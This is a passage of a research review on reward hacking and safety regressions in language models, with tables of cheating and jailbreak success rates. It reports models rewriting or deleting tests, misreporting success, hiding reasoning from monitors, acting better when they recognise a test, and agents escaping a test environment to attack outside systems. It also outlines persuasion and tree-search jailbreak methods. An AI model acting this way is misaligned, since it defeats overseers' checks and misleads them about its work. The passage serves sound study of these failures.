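A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used three such matters of style and also set the grader against users and against an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose during training in every comparison that involved the grader but changed little in comparisons between the other authorities. If later versions were only better at absorbing documents, Δ should have risen in those comparisons too. The rise in the grader comparisons was clear on two of the four main tests and less certain on the other two.

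They then used the same method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

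In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same change.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. On one matter of style, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat therefore seems connected to learning to follow the grader, but the strength of the connection varies between models.

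The o3 results come from a single training run, and customers used a different version from those tested. Unlike the comparisons between finished models, the results follow one model over time, but o3 was also becoming more capable during that run.

### Reinforcement learning or greater capability?

More capable models might cheat more because they find more exploits, whatever their training. Some evidence supports this, since weak models could not complete some of the exploits in the paired comparison. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that all six models they tested cheated more when allowed to reason for longer, with no change to their weights, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models fit this explanation less well, because they cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all.

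If capability were the main cause, the models that solve the most tasks should also cheat the most. Thaman's results do not fit this well:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
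| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally capable, but only o3 cheated on the standard tasks. R1-Zero cheated more than o3 while solving fewer tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate was only about 0.26. In earlier work, Gao and colleagues similarly found that a language model with 6 billion weights exploited a reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, though both are tiny by current standards.

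Opus 4.5's low cheating rate is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning by itself produces cheating, since Thaman describes such training as one part of how Anthropic builds its models. Other training, or better checks during reinforcement learning, can evidently keep the rate low. Cheating still occurs in more recent models. METR's highest detected cheating rate for any public model in its standard agent setup came from GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

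Task difficulty helps to reconcile the two explanations. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks offered the same shortcuts but took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly, compared with 12 for the standard versions. Every model had a higher exploit rate on the harder versions. In the worked example, training favours the exploit because it passes more often than honest work. Greater capability can make an exploit easier to find, but it also makes honest work more likely to pass, so it could increase or reduce cheating.

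The evidence better supports reinforcement learning on a faulty check than greater capability as the cause of reward hacking's return. This training increased cheating in all four pairs of open models, most of all on the kind of task used in training, and in *Countdown-Code* it turned cheating from a few examples into a dominant strategy. Capability mostly determines which exploits a model can carry out. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model to the same level of ability, one with tests it could tamper with and one without, and compare them on new tasks. This would require models at the scale of o3, which outsiders cannot train themselves.

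## Have the treatments for reward hacking held?

If training against a faulty check brought reward hacking back, the natural treatment is to repair the check. Developers and researchers have also penalised cheating during training, added safety training afterwards, given models permission to use an exploit, and told them not to cheat. Most of these treatments have helped on the tasks where people applied them. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat on tests that offer an obvious way to do it, but reward hacking has kept coming back in other settings.

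### Closing the exploits

While developing Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model, Alibaba's Qwen team tried to close an exploit by blocking certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team's agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which agents that can't find leaked answers in one place look for them in another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked outside systems, soon after the company had patched weaknesses that agents had exploited internally.

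Blocking only some exploits leaves the incentive to cheat in place, because any remaining exploit still earns the full reward. Rogero concludes that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but that developers usually can't prevent every form of it.

When developers can close an exploit completely, the treatment may work very well. Evidence for this has to come from small experiments, because researchers have discovered most reward hacking after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). In one such experiment, Wu and Tang (2026, *From Rebound to Remedy*) used reinforcement learning to train two small chat models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In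 one version, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody suggested this. In the other, it had no access to that function.

After training, Wu and Tang gave every model access to the test function and measured how often it cheated. Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of attempts when trained with access and in 2.5% when trained without it. For Llama, the rates were 78.9% and 1.9%. The models trained without access also became better programmers. That version of Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the test problems honestly, compared with 1.2% for the version that had learned to cheat. Closing the exploit during training therefore prevented nearly all cheating, even after the exploit was open again. But Wu and Tang knew exactly what to close because they had created the exploit, while the Qwen team did not know what to close.

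### The rebound

In the version with the exploit, the models often rewrote the tests during roughly the first ten training steps, but their own programs still failed the new tests. Since this earned little reward, they went back to solving the problems honestly for about 15 steps. They then started rewriting the tests again, this time so that any program would pass, and cheating dominated the rest of the training. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

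Cheating was fading around step 20 only because the model's first method of cheating didn't increase its reward. A developer who measured cheating then might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned not to cheat.

Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it. They then limited how many correct programs out of 256 attempts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating.

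This agrees with Thaman's finding that models cheat more on harder versions of the same tasks. A treatment can therefore hold on one set of tasks and fail when the developer moves on to harder ones, because the incentive to cheat depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wu and Tang used models with only 3 to 4 billion weights, chosen because those models had not been through this kind of reinforcement learning before. Larger models with a longer training history may behave differently.

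### Penalising the cheating

If an exploit has to stay open, a developer can try to detect its use and reduce the reward. Wu and Tang did this with the model's own activations. They found a "shortcut" direction much as Aziz and colleagues had found one for harmfulness, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut, and they scored each attempt at a problem along it. They compare the score with those of other attempts in the same group, which gives a number z that is positive for above-average scores. The best version of their penalty changes the reward r of those attempts to

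r′ = r[1 − α σ(z)],

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward.

Suppose a cheating attempt earns the full 3.5 points and has a z of 1, so σ(z) is about 0.73. If α is 1, the attempt still earns about 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 points for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. If α is 2, its reward becomes about −1.6, so the method penalizes the attempt instead of only reducing its reward. This may be why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

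They compared this penalty with several alternatives. The table shows how often the trained models cheated when they had access to the test function.

| Treatment during training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Subtracting a penalty based on the shortcut score | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
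| Multiplying the reward, as in the formula | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| No access to the test function | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The penalty in the formula prevented most of the cheating, but the models still cheated about ten times as often as those that never had access. The AI judge, a version of Claude Haiku asked in general terms whether an attempt exploited the evaluator, did almost as well without access to activations. The Qwen team reached a similar conclusion about its own training. According to Rogero, penalising particular patterns of activity reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

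Penalties are riskier when they depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought, because the model can avoid the penalty by either giving up the shortcut or no longer mentioning it, and it gets the same reward either way.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recognized in 2025 that a model can learn to obscure its reasoning and keep hacking when developers build a chain-of-thought monitor into the reward. The monitor then loses its value for detecting other problems too. A penalty can therefore hide the failure from measurement without stopping it, which leaves a developer worse off than knowing they have no treatment.

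### Safety training afterwards

A developer can try to correct a model after it has learned to cheat, instead of changing the training that taught it to. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Learning to reward hack made their model much more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deceiving people, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. The researchers then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Rogero's summary, this removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

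Mismatched generalisation, the explanation for GPT-4's failures in Zulu, would predict this. If the safety training consists mostly of conversations, it may not change how the model behaves when editing files and running commands. A developer who tested the fix with more conversations would find nothing wrong.

Safety training can also wear off when more training follows. OpenAI researchers found that o3 reasoned more and more about how it would be rewarded as its reinforcement learning progressed, before it had received any safety training. The released version, which had received some safety training, did this less. But when the researchers gave safety-trained models further capability training, reasoning about reward increased again. They did not investigate this in depth, and a model can reason about reward without cheating. If the effect is general, it resembles the way harmless fine-tuning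 weakens refusals, and developers would have to repeat safety training after each round of capability training. It is also unclear whether the safety training had removed the tendency or only hidden it.

### Giving permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer leaves the exploit open during training and tells the model it may use it. A model that takes the shortcut is following instructions, so the reward does not teach it to break rules. The main aim is to prevent the wider misbehaviour that comes with learning to cheat, and the developer still finds flaws in the training environment.

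Researchers understand little about why this works. The effect may depend on how closely the model connects what it learned with the permission it was given. If the connection is loose, the model may cheat without permission, while a model with a tight connection may behave well until something in a prompt resembles the training.

Dubiński and colleagues examine this second danger in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026). They argue that common treatments can hide broad misbehaviour behind contextual triggers, which are prompt features that bring it out. Such a model would pass a standard safety test that did not contain the trigger, and the failure would seem to reopen when a user's prompt happened to include the trigger. Rogero counts this among the gaps in inoculation prompting, which the Anthropic researchers recommend only as one layer of defence.

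### Telling models not to cheat

Users can't retrain a model, but they can forbid cheating in the prompt. This had almost no effect on o3 in METR's 2025 test, but it worked better in a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, described in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. One didn't mention cheating, another included instructions to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer, and the strictest added a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure.

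Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated to pass some tasks under the strictest prompt. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the software that ran the test, much as the Qwen agents had looked for a way around their block. Kouremetis also reports that the instructions increased cheating in four models. The evidence for this increase is weaker because each model attempted only 23 tasks under each prompt, so one more case of cheating would raise a model's rate by more than four points.

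*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that safety reminders and restrictions in the prompt give agents only superficial protection. The difference may partly reflect what people expect of an instruction. A reduction of about three quarters is useful to a customer but not enough for a developer who needs to know that a model will stay within its limits.

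### The record in 2026

Models released in the first half of 2026 cheated often. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer rather than working one out.

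In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. There was so much cheating that METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

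METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, monitored the model's use inside the company, and told METR about the incidents it found. METR reasoned that if these practices had exposed cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also expose more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

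A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its tasks, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system while following set rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

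Questioning the models afterwards could not replace monitoring, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. Baker and colleagues had found that training can lead a model to hide such reasoning, but a model may also leave it out for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, chooses how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

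Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. These rates are far below those on most benchmarks, which often use hard tasks or deliberate temptations, but 2% would still be roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour.

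### Why the benchmarks disagree

If stronger models cheated less, the problem might fade as models improved, but benchmark results conflict on whether they do. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for the GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same trend, except for the Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests agents on long programming tasks, found that more capable models cheat less. AISI saw no clear trend.

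Part of the explanation is that greater ability helps models with both honest work and exploits, and the benchmarks differ in how often honest work can succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On tasks that a model can solve honestly, greater ability may reduce cheating, as easier problems did for Phi-4-mini.

The benchmarks also calculate their rates differently. AISI reports the share of all runs in which a model tried to cheat. Cursor's figure for Opus 4.8 is the share of successful solutions that came from cheating. In this invented example, the two measures move in opposite directions:

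| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 100 | 100 |
| Honest successes | 20 | 60 |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 30 | 25 |
| Successes through cheating | 5 | 20 |
| Attempts as a share of runs | 30% | 25% |
| Cheating as a share of successes | 20% | 25% |

The stronger model tries to cheat slightly less often, but its attempts succeed much more often, so cheating makes up more of its successes.

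The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully someone looks for it. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. In the Dreadnode study, 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. NIST's figure covers all logs while Dreadnode's covers only passes, and the models may have had different internet access, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

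It is still odd that GPT models are the exception in one benchmark and Claude models in another. AISI's explanation is that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, not just on how capable they are. For example, a developer may have trained its models not to rewrite tests without training them not to look up answers. The same model would then look honest on one benchmark and dishonest on another, and there would be no general trend with capability.

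### Do the newest models still cheat?

The argument that developers have solved the problem relies largely on results from GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a separate test of harmful side effects in computer tasks, the failure rate fell from 22.0% to 2.4%.

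The improvement was smaller on work that resembled normal use. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. The flags cover more than cheating, so this result is not directly comparable with the complete fix on the purpose-built test, but the difference suggests that the test overstates the change. OpenAI also warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what these evaluations can show.

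Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI measured this by asking the models to evade a monitor, and attributes the decline to Astra's better control over what it writes on simple tasks and its need for fewer written steps. METR had said it would worry about a situation close to this one, where visible faults become rarer while reasoning becomes less readable. These findings do not show that Astra hides its cheating, and OpenAI found that it still struggles to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. However, a low rate of detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

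METR (2026) studied how far Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, might speed up AI research, but it did not try to assess the model's alignment, so it doesn't settle whether the treatments have held. Better evidence comes from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing results for many developers' models in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

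| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The order at the top means little, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, enough to account for the whole gap between Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between these three models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for a single scenario to explain. Google's two scores suggest that a developer can improve quickly, although Neon and Flash may differ in more than age.

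These results show that the industry as a whole has not solved reward hacking. It is more plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic have, but their scores depend on the test. Goodhart Labs is developing a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks that contain a deliberate temptation to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on this benchmark and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments, and two of them accounted for much of its average.

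In one honeypot where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, its low cheating rates on such tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The added sentence could also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The work took a couple of days and tried this change in only one environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

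The same author gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grader had real flaws. The model exploited them by moving work outside the part of the program that the grader timed and tuning its solution to the test data. In some of the honeypots, it had also misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use different numbers from those in its code. It seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Anthropic's training appears to have made the newest Claude much less likely to take an obvious bait, but not clearly less likely to exploit a badly designed check, which is how reasoning models first learned to cheat.

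## Are newer model versions ever less safe than the ones they replace?

Newer versions are sometimes less safe than older ones, and developers have reported this themselves. The decline is usually limited to particular subjects, and a later release may reverse it. Over several years, models have generally become harder to misuse.

### The regression in Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, less than three months after Fable 5. In its main test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas, Anthropic measured these harmless response rates:

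| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 5.33% of harmful requests, up from 3.06% for Fable 5. The claude.ai system prompt removed about 90% of Fable 5.1's failures and brought it level with Fable 5. The regression therefore mainly affected businesses that connect their own software to the model and have to write their own safety instructions. Anthropic ran the test without some of its production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, so customers would probably see fewer failures.

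Anthropic explains why Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5, its previous release, but not why it scored below Fable 5. Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from responses about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from those about disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. It says it has "observed this pattern in past releases".

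Some of the published figures can be compared directly with Fable 5's. On disordered eating, the new model's harmless response rate was 95.69% (±0.96), down from 97.88% (±0.67) for Fable 5, so the failure rate roughly doubled. Anthropic calls the new model's result comparable to that of Mythos 5, which has the same weights and score as Fable 5, but the two ranges do not overlap. Harmless response rates for child safety and for suicide and self-harm fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

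If all 16 areas counted equally, disordered eating would account for only about 6% of the overall fall. If drugs accounted for the rest, the harmless response rate on drugs would have dropped by about 34 points. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic gives neither the weights nor a separate rate for drugs. But it shows how an overall fall of two points could hide a much larger fall in one area.

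A developer may accept more harmful answers in exchange for fewer refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's results cannot show whether this happened, because the refusal rate had almost no room to fall. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of the harmless requests in the test, and Fable 5.1 refused none.

Anthropic also had a simulated user try to steer the model towards harm over long conversations. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat easier to sway with a justification. For example, it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic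 or historical exercise.

Other behaviour improved, so calling Fable 5.1 simply "safer" or "less safe" would leave out most of these changes. It asked users more directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and it was less likely to suggest physical substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute. Yet it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, which Anthropic considered undesirable even in answers that discouraged self-harm. Without a system prompt, the model also treated opposing political requests more evenly than Mythos 5, scoring 98.3% against 94.9%.

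### The same models under attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under deliberate attack. Another AI model, with its refusals removed, attacked each of them in two ways, using a set of 7,826 harmful requests.

In the persuasion attack, the attacker rewrites a request once, using tactics such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. In tree search, an adaptive attack, the attacker writes several versions, keeps the most promising and revises them over up to three rounds. Together, the two methods produced 15,652 attempts per target. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges rated harmful.

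| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than either. Static obfuscation had near-zero success rates against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a result that also comes from Franco's study, not from Anthropic. Franco did not try these attacks on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether that protection carried over.

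The last two rows exclude attempts that got an empty reply. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of all attempts and Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search disappears once the unanswered attempts are removed, so Franco considers only the persuasion result a genuine loss of robustness. But because an empty reply does no harm, the unadjusted figures are more relevant to how often an attacker succeeds, and they rose under both methods.

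Some of the empty replies may have come from safety classifiers rather than the model. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges with its Fable models, and in Fable 5.1 it changed the cybersecurity classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests. If such classifiers were active during Franco's tests, they could explain some of the difference between the models.

Fable 5 was the safest of the three models however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 was worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but slightly better when one or two were enough. When all five had to agree, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is easier to attack than Fable 5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is easier to attack than Opus 4.8.

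### Did the model change, or the attacker?

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. A better attacker could raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker. Franco acknowledges this but gives reasons to think it does not explain the whole increase.

Successes rose 18-fold under persuasion and by about three quarters under tree search. A more persuasive attacker could produce this pattern. Persuasion gives the attacker a single try, so success depends on how well it writes, while tree search lets it recover from a poor start. The uneven rise is therefore only weak evidence that a stronger attacker was not the cause, since that argument assumes a stronger attacker would help about equally with both methods.

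Another reason is that tree search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker should not cause. This is better evidence that the model itself changed, but it is little help in estimating how much of the rise under persuasion came from the model. Franco defends the direction of the overall result, not its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

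Anthropic's results make a real regression more likely. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 even on Anthropic's single-request test, which involved no attacker model. Anthropic's policy experts also found Fable 5.1 easier to sway with an apparently legitimate reason, the kind a persuasion attack supplies.

Franco read a random sample of the answers that Fable 5.1 gave to persuasion attacks and that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational tone, then gave the requested content anyway. One condemned a request as emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Anthropic had described the same pattern in answers about drugs. People could reasonably disagree about how harmful such a list is, since someone in an abusive relationship might need it.

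### Which subjects got worse

Franco's categories show where the extra failures occurred. The table gives the number of successful attacks under both methods. Every model faced the same requests, so the numbers in each row are comparable.

| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and economic harm | 167 | 35 | 275 |
| Advice and manipulation | 120 | 104 | 303 |
| Hate, insults and discrimination | 108 | 87 | 249 |
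| Physical safety, including drugs | 73 | 37 | 142 |
| Sexual, violent or culturally offensive content | 59 | 32 | 102 |
| Misinformation and politics | 37 | 41 | 77 |
| Intellectual property | 13 | 3 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 134 | 4 | 17 |
| Privacy | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Child safety | 161 | 77 | 75 |

The top three rows account for about 70% of the net increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on psychological manipulation (45.6%), followed by white-collar crime (31.7%).

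The child safety total hardly changed because successful attacks fell from 76 to 41 under tree search but rose from 1 to 34 under persuasion. A developer who tested only with tree search would have reported a clear improvement.

Fable 5.1 was much harder to misuse for hacking than Opus 4.8, but easier to misuse for fraud. Fable 5 was the safest of the three overall but the worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded.

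### Regressions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reported a smaller regression in December 2025, in its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some "illicit" requests, OpenAI's category for advice on breaking the law, and the company said it would investigate further.

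This release therefore improved one product and weakened another. The weakened product still scored above the October version of GPT-5 Instant, so a customer who had skipped GPT-5.1 would have seen only an improvement. GPT-5 also had mixed results in the study by Ford and colleagues, improving on text but getting worse on images.

Google's open Gemma models had a larger dip in safety. Mitra's automated search alters and recombines jailbreaks, keeping the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and subject. Mitra also sent each model 400 harmful requests without any evolved jailbreaks. All figures below are attack success rates.

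| Test | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Evolved attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Evolved attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With three runs per model, complete separation between two models would occur by chance one time in ten, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The number of original requests that drew harmful answers also rose from about 21 for Gemma 2 to about 45 for Gemma 3, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally safe.

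The study's judge, a small Llama model, is a weakness. Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 answers that the judge had called harmful, and it agreed on 34. This makes the exact rates doubtful, though the two models agreed much more often on whether an answer was a refusal, and Gemma 3 also refused least.

Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests the redesign may have disrupted the safety training for text. Changes in the training data or method could also explain the dip in safety. So could greater capability, which gives an automated search more to exploit. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so adding image input does not necessarily make a model less safe.

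The recovery was uneven across subjects. Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall and almost eliminated successful attacks on cybercrime, but it was much easier to attack on misinformation than Gemma 1 or Gemma 2. The misinformation results varied widely between runs, and the two judges agreed on only six of nine harmful verdicts there. Even so, misinformation attacks succeeded on average about seven times as often against Gemma 4 as against Gemma 1.

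### What happens between the first and last versions

The attack success rate fell from 21.3% for Gemma 1 to 12.3% for Gemma 4, but it rose in between, which a comparison of only those two versions would miss. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examined insecure code, meaning programs that work but contain a security weakness, and found similar dips in safety in other model families. Producing such code is a different failure from answering a harmful request, because the user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the problem.

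They tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive versions from each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and the researchers ran each program against both ordinary inputs and an attack. Suppose p of the 100 programs for a task work, and b of them both work and resist the attack. If someone picks k of the 100 at random, the chance of getting at least one working program is

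func@k = 1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of getting at least one that is also secure, func-sec@k, uses b instead of p. The researchers average both over all tasks and define the gap as

Δ(k) = func@k − func-sec@k.

The table shows how the gap at k = 50 changed in each developer's flagship models, in percentage points relative to the first version. A positive number means the gap widened.

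| Developer | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| Google | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| MiniMax | −0.2 (not significant) | −8.5 |
| Z.ai | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Alibaba | +7.4 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Moonshot | +3.6 | no significant change |

Comparing only Z.ai's first and newest versions shows an improvement of 7.7 points but misses the middle version, GLM 4.7, which was worse than both. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the same comparison would suggest little change, although the gap widened and then narrowed again. Alibaba's middle version was specialised for code, which may partly explain its worse result.

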